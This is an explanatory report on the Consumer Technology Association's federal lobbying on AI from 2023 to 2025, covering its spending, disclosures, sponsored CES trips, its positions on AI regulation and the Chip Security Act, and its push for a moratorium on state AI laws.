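# The Consumer Technology Association's federal lobbying on AI policy and preemption, 2023–2025

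## The association, its lobbying spending and how it compares

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) is a United States trade association of more than 1,200 technology companies, based in Arlington, Virginia. It owns CES, the trade show held in Las Vegas each January, and lobbies Congress, federal agencies and the White House on tariffs, privacy, radio spectrum, medical devices and, increasingly since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI). Its central request on AI has been preemption, in which federal law overrides state or local law on the same subject. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, and courts can also infer preemption where a state law conflicts with a federal one.

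### Members, leaders and funding

The group began in 1924 as the Radio Manufacturers Association and took its present name in 2015, after sixteen years as the Consumer Electronics Association. Its members include Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, according to CNS Maryland, a news service at the University of Maryland. Most members are much smaller. An older World Economic Forum profile, *Consumer Technology Association (CTA)*, classed 80 percent of the 2,200 members CTA had at the time as small businesses and start-ups.

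Gary Shapiro was president and chief executive of the Consumer Technology Association in 2023, when it promoted Kinsey Fabrizio to senior vice president for CES and membership. By 2024 Fabrizio was president and Shapiro remained chief executive. In 2026 Fabrizio became chief executive as well as president, and Shapiro became executive chair. Michael Petricone, senior vice president for government affairs, and Tiffany Moore, senior vice president for political and industry affairs, run the lobbying, and Moore signs the federal filings.

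CTA's income comes mainly from its trade show, CES. In 2024 it had revenue of $153.8 million, according to Siviq's *Consumer Technology Association*, a digest of the group's tax returns. Program services accounted for $123.8 million of that, about 80 percent, and investments for most of the rest. Since CTA reported no contributions, membership dues must fall under program services along with CES income.

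The pandemic gives a rough way to separate CES revenue from dues and other services. CES went online in January 2021, and CTA's program revenue fell from $127.4 million in 2020 to $18.3 million in 2021, according to the returns in ProPublica's *Consumer Technology Association*. Dues and all other services therefore earned at most $18.3 million in 2021. If they earned about the same in 2020, the physical show accounted for at least 85 percent of that year's program revenue. This is an inference from one abnormal year, but it is consistent with the 2024 return, in which CTA's five highest-paid contractors all supplied venues, transport or other services for CES.

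Lobbying is a small part of CTA's budget. The association reported to the tax authorities that it spent $5.02 million on lobbying and political work in 2024, about 4.5 percent of its expenses. It ran a surplus of $42.1 million that year, so it could have spent much more.

### What the yearly totals contain

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an organization with its own lobbyists must file a report every quarter. The report gives a single total for expenses and lists the issues and bills the organization lobbied on, the chambers and agencies it contacted, and the names of its lobbyists. OpenSecrets, a nonpartisan research group, compiles the quarterly reports into yearly totals.

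| Year | CTA's federal lobbying | Compiled by |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.92 million | OpenSecrets |
| 2024 | $4.98 million | OpenSecrets |
| 2025 | Below $10.8 million | Legis1 |

The 2025 entry is an upper limit, based on Legis1's *Lobbying Organizations*. *Lobbying Organizations* ranks the 50 largest spenders of 2025, the last of which spent $10.8 million, and CTA is not among them. The 27 percent rise from 2023 to 2024 is more certain, but its cause is hard to establish. CTA was working on several issues in those years, and U.S. Senate registration records show that it also hired the outside firms S-3 Group in April 2023, McDermott+ in January 2024 and Mercury Public Affairs in November 2024.

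Adding outside firms' reported income from CTA to CTA's own lobbying expenses counts the same money twice. An organization's expense total is supposed to cover its whole lobbying effort, including staff time and hired firms, and each firm also reports its fees as income in a separate filing. West Front Strategies, for instance, reported $40,000 from CTA in every quarter from the spring of 2020 to early 2024, according to ProPublica.

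OpenSecrets puts CTA's 2024 lobbying spending at $4.98 million, within one percent of the $5.02 million in the association's tax return. CTA paid outside lobbyists $2.31 million that year, which suggests that nearly half of its lobbying money goes to hired firms. OpenSecrets is unlikely to have counted those fees twice, because that would have produced a total near $7.3 million.

Filers choose among three accounting methods that determine what they count as lobbying. CTA's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the first quarter of 2025 describes all three. Method A uses the Lobbying Disclosure Act's own definitions, Method B uses section 6033(b)(8) of the Internal Revenue Code, and Method C uses section 162(e), which stops businesses from deducting lobbying costs from their taxable income. CTA chose Method C in the third quarter of 2022, when it reported $750,000 (U.S. Senate, 2022). It was probably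 still using Method C in 2024, because its lobbying total for that year closely matched the figure on its tax return, and a total calculated under Method A would be less likely to match it so closely.

Method C uses the definition of lobbying in Section 162(e), which includes lobbying of state legislatures and campaigns to sway the general public, while the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definitions leave out both. Section 162(e) covers fewer contacts with the executive branch, mostly those with the president's staff and the most senior officials. A Method C total can therefore include money CTA spent lobbying state legislatures and omit some of what it spent lobbying agency staff.

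CTA also lobbies state governments. In Minnesota alone it spent $10,000 in 2023, $35,000 in 2024 and $40,000 in 2025, according to the State Disclosure Platform's *Consumer Technology Assn*. Amounts that small would barely change the federal total, but similar spending across many states could add up, and the federal filings don't provide a way to subtract it.

### Why the reports yield no dollar figure for AI

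AI lobbying is hard to isolate in federal filings because filers sort their work under broad issue codes, and AI has no code of its own. Organizations choose another category and write AI into a free-text field, as Tanglis and O'Grady of the advocacy group Public Citizen explain in *Generative Influence* (2026). CTA's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter of 2025 lists 15 codes and mentions AI under four of them.

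| Issue area | AI entries | Some other entries in the same area |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Executive order on exporting the "American AI Technology Stack" | Tariffs on China and Canada, digital trade rules |
| Consumer issues | "Issues related to artificial intelligence"; support for the proposed AI moratorium | Draft privacy legislation, security of connected devices |
| Computer industry | A bill to give researchers access to AI resources; "issues related to artificial intelligence"; support for the moratorium | Quantum computing, sharing of cybersecurity information |
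| Health | "Issues related to health AI" | Telehealth, digital therapeutics |

The moratorium in these entries was a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws. The other eleven areas were the environment, communications, immigration, transportation, homeland security, finance, law enforcement, labor and antitrust, copyright and patents, taxation, and energy. Transportation is a borderline case because CTA listed autonomous vehicles there without using the term AI.

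The association reports a single expense total for all 15 issue areas, so an analyst would have to choose a way to estimate the share spent on AI. AI appears in 4 of the 15 areas (27 percent) and 7 of the 61 individual entries (about 11 percent). Neither percentage measures spending, because a bill fills one line whether it took weeks of a lobbyist's time or came up once in a meeting.

Reports by outside firms add little information about CTA's spending on AI lobbying. West Front's fee of $40,000 a quarter covered privacy, patents, antitrust and several other subjects, but the firm did not list AI among them. McDermott+ worked for CTA on AI in health care from 2024 until August 2026, but Legis1 found that the firm's quarterly filings showed $0 until the third quarter of 2026, when it reported $30,000.

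Even the timing of an entry is approximate. CTA listed support for the moratorium in its report for July to September 2025, although the Senate had struck the provision from the budget bill on July 1. Its first-quarter report, which covers the period to March 31, lists a resolution about an emergency that the president declared on April 2. Evidently, some entries carry over from one report to the next, and others reflect what the lobbyists were working on when they filled in the form.

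CTA's lobbying reports are better evidence of what it worked on than of how much it spent. They show that AI became a regular part of its federal work. In the third quarter of 2022, CTA named AI in one of 14 issue areas, in a line that also covered virtual and augmented reality. It named AI in three of 14 in the first quarter of 2025 and in four of 15 in the third.

AI was still only one of many issues CTA lobbied on. The bill that CTA and its hired firms reported most often in the 118th Congress (2023–2024) was the AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act, which would require carmakers to keep AM radio in new cars. OpenSecrets counted 12 reports that mention it, compared with 8 for the American Privacy Rights Act and 7 for a bill on the right to repair vehicles. Like the issue-area counts, these don't measure the effort spent on each bill, but they do make it hard to treat CTA's yearly total as an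 AI budget.

### CTA beside other lobbies

CTA spends modestly on lobbying compared with Washington's largest lobbies. Meta spent $8 million in the first three months of 2025 and Amazon spent $4.3 million, according to Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025). Meta spent more in that quarter than CTA did in all of 2024.

The table below compares CTA with two of its largest members, with the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents business in general, and with five other trade groups active on technology policy: the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), BSA (the Software Alliance) and NetChoice. The spending figures come from Legis1, and the lobbyist counts come from Tanglis and O'Grady, who searched House disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data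 centers.

| Organization | Federal lobbying, 2025 | Lobbyists reporting AI work, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | $71.2 million | 91 |
| Meta | $30.0 million | 55 |
| Amazon | $18.8 million | 48 |
| ITI | Below $10.8 million | 45 |
| CTA | Below $10.8 million | No more than 28 |
| TechNet, CCIA, BSA, NetChoice | Below $10.8 million each | No more than 28 each |

A ceiling in the table means the organization falls outside the published ranking. CTA is separate from CTIA, the wireless industry's association, which ranks eighth in spending with $23.4 million.

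Legis1 warns that spending by an organization with both in-house staff and outside firms can be counted in more than one way, and that other tallies of the same filings may differ. Any such error would have to be very large to change the ranking here, since CTA's 2024 total is about a fourteenth of what the Chamber spent in 2025. Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, put the combined federal lobbying of eight large technology, AI and social media companies at $71 million in 2025, roughly what the Chamber spent alone.

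The lobbyist counts are broader than they appear, because they include anyone who worked in an issue area where the client mentioned AI, whatever else that person did. CTA named five lobbyists in each of the two 2025 reports discussed above, and all five worked in at least one such area. Because staff changed between the reports, they cover seven people in total. This method therefore counts CTA's entire in-house team as AI lobbyists, including those who spent the year on tariffs. The same caution applies to the Chamber's 91, since Legis1 credits it with 95 in-house lobbyists in total.

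The method is more useful for measuring the growth of AI lobbying, because it is equally loose every year. Tanglis and O'Grady found 1,332 people lobbying on AI issues in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, when they made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. The number of clients rose from 304 to 1,024 over the same period. CTA's growing attention to AI was therefore part of a wider increase in AI lobbying. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the lobbyist-client pairings in 2025. Public Citizen urges Congress to reject blanket preemption, but its counts are based on public filings that anyone can search.

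Bloomberg Government calculated that AI issues brought lobbying firms almost $92 million in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). Firms report one fee per client, however many issues the work covers, so such an estimate depends on a rule for how much of each fee to count as AI lobbying. It also covers only the firms' income and excludes the cost of in-house staff such as CTA's.

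OpenSecrets found that 24 of the 32 people who lobbied for CTA in 2024 had previously held government posts. Most of the 32 probably worked for hired firms, since CTA names few lobbyists in its own reports. All six people whom ProPublica lists for West Front had worked in Congress or the executive branch. Among CTA's own staff, Samuel Negatu had been legislative director to a Democratic congressman and an official in the trade representative's office, and Pat Pelletier had been chief of staff to a Republican congressman. Such experience makes it easier to get meetings, but it is common among Washington lobbyists and so does little to distinguish CTA from its rivals.

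### Donations, grants and trips to CES

CTA's political action committee, which collects donations from member companies' executives and passes them to candidates and parties, is small. It took in $225,474 and spent $345,647 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Consumer Technology Association Pac*. That spending was about 7 percent of CTA's lobbying spending that year. OpenSecrets, which also counts personal donations by people connected with CTA, put the group's federal contributions at $519,287 for the 2023–24 election cycle, with 55 percent going to Republicans and 45 percent to Democrats. The near-even split looks more like an effort to keep good relations with both parties than an attempt to decide elections.

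The association also makes grants to policy groups. In 2024, according to Siviq's account of its tax return, it gave $35,000 to Americans for Tax Reform, $25,000 to the Center for Democracy & Technology, $18,743 to the R Street Institute and $15,000 to the Competitive Enterprise Institute. It also gave $15,000 to the foundation of the National Conference of State Legislatures and $12,000 to the American Legislative Exchange Council, both of which work with state lawmakers. CTA described all of these grants as general support, so none of them can be tied to AI.

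Unlike most trade groups, CTA has an event that congressional staff want to attend, CES. The Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, whose findings appeared in CNS Maryland, built a database of about 17,000 privately sponsored trips by House members and staff. The center found that CES was the top technology-related destination and that CTA was the leading sponsor of travel there. From 2012 to 2023, CTA paid for about 400 trips by staffers and 34 by members. The trips were cheap, at about $2,000 per traveler in 2023, when CTA spent almost $90,000 on at least 45 people. In 2024, CTA brought at least 42 House staffers, half of whom worked for the Energy and Commerce Committee or for members who sat on it. That committee handles much of the technology legislation that CTA cares about.

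These trips are legal. After the lobbyist Jack Abramoff's conviction in 2006, Congress barred lobbyists from more than minimal involvement in organizing travel for members and staff. Under a narrow exception, a lobbying organization may hold one day of sessions related to a traveler's official work and pay for two hotel nights if the distance from Washington requires it. Shapiro has called the law "extremely restrictive" and argued that it keeps lawmakers from learning about new technology.

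It is uncertain how much influence the trips give CTA. The Howard Center approached more than 75 former staffers and five representatives who had attended, and only six former staffers agreed to talk, all anonymously. One, a former Republican committee aide, said that CTA chose panelists to suit its members and that nobody there expected a balanced discussion. Others asked why a conversation with a lobbyist in Las Vegas deserved more scrutiny than the same conversation in Washington. That objection has some force, because CTA also reaches staffers who never go to Las Vegas. It escorts its members around Capitol Hill during an annual lobbying week and shows off their products at its row house nearby.

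The travel records show that CTA had the attention of people who draft legislation. Showing that this attention changed a bill would require comparing staffers who went on the trips with similar staffers who did not, which the Howard Center did not attempt. It also did not examine travel by senators and their aides, because the Senate's disclosure forms do not record sponsors and destinations in a way that is easy to analyze.

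## What CTA asked for in federal AI bills and executive actions

In September 2023 CTA published an outline for a federal AI law, the National AI Policy and Regulatory Framework. It cited the framework repeatedly over the next year and a half while lobbying the Biden administration and then the Trump administration. The framework is a convenient baseline for seeing which of CTA's positions changed.

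### The 2023 framework

CTA announced the framework in *CTA Outlines Approach Governing AI Policy, Research and Standards* (2023) and wanted Congress to enact it. CTA's later summary, *Shaping the Responsible Future of AI for a Better World*, gives the main terms. Developers and deployers of AI systems would have to adopt procedures to map, measure, manage and govern risks, the four functions of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Further obligations would apply only to "high-risk" systems. The law would also expressly preempt all state and local regulation of AI. CTA's March 2025 request was narrower, asking for preemption of "conflicting or inconsistent" state laws.

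The framework divides responsibility among three groups. Developers build AI systems, deployers put them into service, and "implementers" are end users who incorporate a system's functions or outputs into their own activities. According to the Consumer Technology Association's *Comments on National Institute of Standards and Technology's Request for Information* (2024), implementers would also have to reduce risks in high-risk applications. Developers would tell deployers whether they had tested a system as far as possible for accuracy, robustness and unintended bias. CTA later added that any new obligations should reflect a company's size, revenue, age and number of users.

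The framework also includes a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from liability or penalties if it follows a named standard. Shapiro (2023), in *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro*, told a Senate forum that a company could qualify by certifying its own compliance with an accepted standard or by having a third party certify it. The framework would thus have imposed a fairly light legal duty on every developer and deployer.

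CTA took positions on at least two AI bills in the 118th Congress. It supported the CREATE AI Act, which would create a national resource giving researchers, students and entrepreneurs access to AI tools. It welcomed the risk-based approach of the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act but did not endorse the bill. CTA also urged lawmakers to treat high-risk systems equally "regardless of their size". If "their" refers to companies, that request conflicts with the allowance for company size.

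### From "continued progress" to "misguided"

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. The same day, CTA's *CEO Statement on AI Executive Order* (2023) called it "continued progress" and praised its provisions on skilled immigration. Nine days later, CTA published a much more critical assessment by its head of government affairs, *The Good, and the Gaps, in Biden's AI Strategy* (Petricone, 2023). Petricone objected to a larger role for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), possible new rules across health care, and government-written standards for advanced models. He also objected to using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies notify the government about training and results before releasing a product.

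In March 2025, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) told the Trump White House that Biden's AI order reflected a "misguided approach". It again criticized the use of the Defense Production Act, this time for "know your customer" data collection and disclosure rules. CTA had made its main objections within days of the order, so the change was mostly in tone.

CTA did change its position on other matters, most clearly on the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Petricone cited the companies' voluntary safety protocols as a reason that mandatory reporting was unnecessary. CTA cited the commitments again in its 2024 comments to NIST, as evidence that industry was already acting on AI-generated content. In October 2025, it asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to "formally dissolve or sunset" the commitments,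 saying that their status had become ambiguous. A statement that they remained voluntary would also have resolved the ambiguity, while preserving an example of the self-regulation CTA favors.

In 2024 CTA told NIST that there was consensus on red-teaming high-risk AI systems (deliberately attacking them to find flaws) before deployment. In March 2025 it urged the U.S. government to oppose foreign governments that require pre-deployment tests of AI models. In October it asked that any mandatory testing take place in a company's home country. These positions can be reconciled, since a company can support testing as good practice and still oppose a foreign legal requirement, but CTA's emphasis had shifted toward limiting mandates.

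### Requests for the AI Action Plan

CTA made its March 2025 criticism of Biden's order in comments on the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published that July. CTA wanted the government to rely first on self-regulation and established industry standards and, where possible, to use regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision with some rules relaxed. It wanted new regulation only when "absolutely necessary", after a cost-benefit analysis based on a public record, and only for specific uses of AI. This test puts the burden of proof on regulators and works better for harms whose frequency and cost are known than for rare or new ones.

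CTA proposed the safe harbor again in these comments, giving NIST's framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, as examples of qualifying standards. Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO 42001. NIST's framework is looser, and in 2024 CTA had praised it because companies could use all or part of it as they saw fit. A company that certified its own compliance would therefore have considerable say over what compliance meant, unless Congress or an agency set minimum requirements. CTA also wanted any new obligations to exempt businesses already subject to sector-specific rules, such as those in health care and finance.

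CTA accepted that some binding rules might be needed for "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. It asked the government to fund research into measuring these models' capabilities in areas related to national security, and then to write "narrowly tailored requirements" for models that reach those capabilities. This departs from CTA's usual view that rules should apply to uses of AI rather than to models. In the 2024 comments, CTA had already said that guidance on testing models for knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons would be useful. CTA did not propose a threshold or say what the requirements should contain, so it is hard to tell how much it conceded.

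On copyright, Shapiro argued in 2023 that fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, was essential to training generative AI, and that only a system's final output should raise concerns about infringement. In its 2025 comments, CTA still held that companies may train on publicly available works, but added that copyright holders must be able to opt out. This was a concession to authors and publishers, though they would still have to object work by work or site by site instead of being asked for permission in advance.

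### Liability and privacy

In October 2025, CTA submitted comments to the White House science office, which had asked for examples of rules that hold back AI. CTA wrote that existing liability doctrines had not kept pace. This contradicted its position two years earlier, when Shapiro told the Senate that product liability law was "well-suited" to AI, though lawmakers should update it from time to time.

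CTA asked for a rule under which a company is liable only when harm is clearly linked to its own actions and to foreseeable risks within its control. Companies that follow recognized standards would also get a safe harbor or an affirmative defense, which a defendant must prove in court. Such a rule would probably narrow strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it took care. In 2023, Shapiro had already cited the laws that shield internet platforms from some defamation and copyright suits as a model for protecting developers from lawsuits.

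CTA's position on privacy was steadier. It wanted one federal privacy law that overrides state laws, and Shapiro had rejected a federal minimum that states could add to. He cited an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, that the lack of such a law would cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. That estimate covers privacy laws and does not directly measure the cost of AI laws.

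In the October comments, CTA said the law should contain no private right of action, so individuals could not sue under it and enforcement would fall to public authorities. But CTA also asked the FTC in the same filing to concentrate on intentional misuse and deception. It supported a review of past FTC orders, citing two 2024 cases against sellers of location data as examples of overbroad restrictions. Together, these requests would reduce both private and public enforcement.

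### NIST's framework as a shield and as a baseline

In its October comments, CTA made two requests about NIST's AI Risk Management Framework that seem to conflict. It asked the government to treat companies that align with that framework and with NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework as compliant for AI governance purposes. It also asked the administration to revise the AI framework urgently, because state bills increasingly used it as a "de-facto baseline and regulatory anchor". Seven months earlier, CTA had called the AI framework widely accepted and critically important.

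The requests are consistent if CTA's concern is the framework's legal effect and who controls it. A safe harbor protects companies that follow the framework without requiring them to do so, while a mandatory baseline makes ignoring it illegal, so CTA could want the first and oppose the second. It could also want the administration to settle the text before any legal protection depends on it. A revision also has a practical advantage, since the administration can order one without waiting for Congress to preempt state law.

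Some states had used the framework in much the way CTA recommends, which is a problem for this reading. In a footnote to its March comments, CTA supported its own safe harbor proposal by citing Colorado's AI law, which makes compliance with the framework an affirmative defense, and a Virginia bill that would have presumed compliance for systems that conform to the framework. Provisions like these make the framework both a regulatory anchor and a safe harbor. If that use of the framework is a reason to revise it urgently, CTA is objecting to an arrangement it had just cited as a precedent.

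Revising the framework also weakens the certainty that a safe harbor is supposed to provide. CTA asked for a text that reflects the Trump administration's priorities, and a later administration could rewrite it to reflect its own. Companies would then need to know which version protected them, and the effect of a state law that refers to the framework might change without a vote in the state legislature. CTA did not identify any passage it wanted NIST to change. The requests for a revision and a safe harbor can work together, but only if the revised text stays stable and CTA accepts state safe harbors as well as federal ones. CTA gave no assurance on either point in its October comments.

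### The Chip Security Act

CTA worked on the details of the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447). A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, in response to reports that smugglers were moving export-controlled AI chips into China, according to Reuters (2025). CTA objected to the bill's method of enforcing export controls but did not oppose the controls themselves. In March 2025 it had supported their continued use against adversaries and asked for more resources for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them.

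As introduced, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export. Companies with export licenses or other authorizations would also have to report credible information about diverted chips. In its October comments, CTA said there was "no known feasible, real-world location verification solution for AI chips". It argued that GPS and network methods are imprecise and easy to fool, and that location tracking exists in whole devices or systems but not inside chips. CTA said that building it into chips could require extra components, a power source or entirely new designs, and could create new security holes. It also warned that foreign customers would fear surveillance and buy from suppliers outside the United States.

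House drafters had already addressed some of this in their July 2025 redraft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which would accept on-site audits, certifications by American companies that keep secure control of the chips, or "ping" checks. In a ping check, a trusted server at a known location sends a signal and times the chip's response. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The redraft also said that the bill should not be read as requiring location hardware on the chip. The table compares the redraft with CTA's five requests, which came three months later.

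| CTA's request, October 2025 | July 2025 redraft |
|---|---|
| Have NIST and industry assess feasibility and create standards before any mandate | Not met: Commerce would study stronger mechanisms, but the first mandate would not wait for the study |
| Limit the bill to high-risk items and define terms such as "other authorizations" | Partly met: Commerce could limit coverage to AI data-center products, but the term stayed undefined |
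| Place reporting duties on chipmakers with technical access, with exceptions for allied governments and offline operations | Not met: the duty stayed with holders of export authorizations, without those exceptions |
| Define how long to keep data and how often to report | Not met: holders would report "promptly" |
| Allow at least two years | Partly met: one year instead of 180 days |

CTA's technical objection is therefore strongest against a tracker built into the chip, which the redraft would not have required. Its remark that tracking already exists at the system level helps the sponsors, since their alternatives include checks outside the chip. CTA's objection about timing and standards is stronger, because a year is short for setting up a worldwide verification scheme and the redraft left the choice of method largely to Commerce.

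The redraft also addressed the commercial objection. Its drafters argued that better tracking could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The redraft allowed the requirements to be waived if foreign competition undermined the bill's goals, but only after Commerce had tried to extend US export rules to the foreign products.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill supported the AI Action Plan and had benefited from industry feedback. The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), kept the one-year deadline. Rehman suspects that chip industry pressure had lengthened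 it. CTA's October filing cannot have caused that change, because the July redraft already contained the longer deadline.

Later evidence also weakened the claim that no feasible method exists. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. But in December 2025, two months after CTA's filing, Nvidia had announced a tool that lets customers monitor chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to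 which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", a more cautious position than CTA's.

By July 2026 the bill was due to go into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Negotiations over it were still under way in mid-November.

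## CTA's case for overriding state AI laws

In 2025 CTA went from requesting preemption in general to campaigning for one provision, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws. House Republicans put the moratorium into that year's budget bill in May, and the Senate voted to remove it on July 1. CTA backed the moratorium before the vote and asked for it again afterwards.

### What the House passed

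The House Energy and Commerce Committee published the first text of the moratorium shortly before a drafting session on May 13. It would bar states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, according to the text quoted by Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22. By then, IAPP reported, drafters had limited the moratorium to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties.

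The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), by a group that opposed the moratorium, reproduces the passed text, which barred states from enforcing any existing or future law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" the covered systems. Legislatures could still pass AI laws, as Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* points out, but they had little reason to pass laws they could not enforce. The broad definition of an automated decision system included any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace" a human decision. That would seem to include statistical credit scoring, which is much older than chatbots.

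Besides criminal laws, the text exempted any law that met three conditions. The law's main purpose and effect had to be removing legal obstacles to AI or speeding its adoption. The law could not place substantive requirements on AI, except under federal law or under a "generally applicable law" that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and equal.

The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so a law had to meet all of them. Ordinary fraud and civil rights statutes are not meant to help AI spread, so read literally they fail the test. They would survive only if a court decided that they did not "regulate" AI. The drafters probably meant to spare such laws, since the words about general laws would otherwise have almost no effect, but the text did not plainly exempt them.

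### The Senate's broadband condition and the five-year deal

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. Under its Byrd Rule, senators can strike provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and keeping such a provision takes 60 votes. A ban on state enforcement with no funding attached was unlikely to survive, so on June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, tied the moratorium to federal funding. Roll Call (2025) reported that the committee's draft added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which funds internet service in underserved areas. To be eligible, states would have to pause their AI regulation.

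A revision on June 25 called the moratorium a "temporary pause" and applied it for ten years to states "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated". Cruz said these amounts were only the new $500 million. But *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), an analysis by the Center for American Progress, says "this section" was the statute behind the whole $42.45 billion program. The center opposed the moratorium, but Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, also thought a court would most likely read the text that way. They added that AI companies could probably enforce the pause themselves, by suing a state or raising it as a defense.

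The committee rewrote the text on June 27, and the Senate parliamentarian cleared the provision the same day. The center acknowledged that the changes addressed nearly all of its points about the older money. According to *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (Neenan, 2025), Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, still maintained that the Commerce Department could make states take the new money.

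On June 29 Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. The deal cut the moratorium to five years and, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*, exempted state laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name or likeness. The exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. LawAI, a legal research group, expected that test to lead to a lot of litigation and doubted that it would protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Axios (2025) reported that objections centered on the same words, and Blackburn soon abandoned the deal.

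Marsha Blackburn then joined Cantwell, Ed Markey and Susan Collins in an amendment to strike the moratorium. It passed 99–1 on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The margin overstates opposition to preemption, because even Cruz voted to remove the provision. But it does show that almost no senator would defend the remaining provision once the compromise had failed.

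### CTA's requests before and after the vote

CTA had begun the year with a more conventional request, for a federal law that would replace the state rules it preempted. In March it told the White House that the AI Action Plan should "ideally" become a statute that preempted conflicting state laws. It counted 781 AI bills in 47 state legislatures in the first 66 days of the year. On April 2 the Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked a House Judiciary subcommittee for a "risk-based, sector-specific federal framework" that would override conflicting state mandates. Under the moratorium, by contrast, states would stop enforcing their laws before Congress decided what to put in their place.

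CTA backed a moratorium on state AI laws as soon as the House committee proposed it. In May, it filed its *CTA E&C Statement for the Record on State AI Moratorium* with the committee (Consumer Technology Association, 2025). On May 20, two days before the House vote, three leaders of CTA's Entrepreneur Council wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson. They described the moratorium as "pausing state-level fragmentation while Congress develops a risk-based federal framework" and offered CTA's 2023 framework as a model (Consumer Technology Association, 2025).

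In a June 24 letter, Shapiro asked Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer to "preserve the 10-year moratorium" in the final bill (Consumer Technology Association, 2025). The Senate draft had tied the moratorium to broadband money almost three weeks earlier, but Shapiro did not mention that condition. He described a plain ban on enforcement, which was closer to the House version.

CTA kept seeking a moratorium after the defeat in July. On September 10 the Consumer Technology Association (2025) urged a Senate subcommittee to "enshrine the national framework" and credited the AI Action Plan with calling for a moratorium. A week later Kinsey Fabrizio asked a House subcommittee for a ten-year moratorium on enforcement (*Testimony of Kinsey Fabrizio*, 2025). In her opening statement, printed in the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), she called it a "10-year pause" that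 would give Congress time to write a preemptive law. Neither her written testimony nor her opening statement offered a shorter period or the exemptions that Blackburn had negotiated. These requests probably explain why CTA's lobbying report for July to September still listed support for the moratorium.

Shapiro made the case to the public in *Trump gets it right on AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), citing a Colorado law that he said would make large AI platforms "test for every possible harmful use". Cantwell's summary of the law describes a much narrower duty to take reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of discrimination in high-risk systems. Shapiro noted, more accurately, that Colorado's legislators had postponed the law by five months.

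On October 27 the Consumer Technology Association asked the White House science office to "formally call for a moratorium on state AI laws". The request suggests that CTA did not think the Action Plan had already done so, despite what it had told the Senate in September. CTA also said state laws were diverging on frontier models, automated decisions, employment tools and commercial chatbots.

### The defense bill and the December executive order

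Supporters of preemption next tried to add it to the annual defense bill. White House AI adviser David Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on November 18. Two weeks later, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision.

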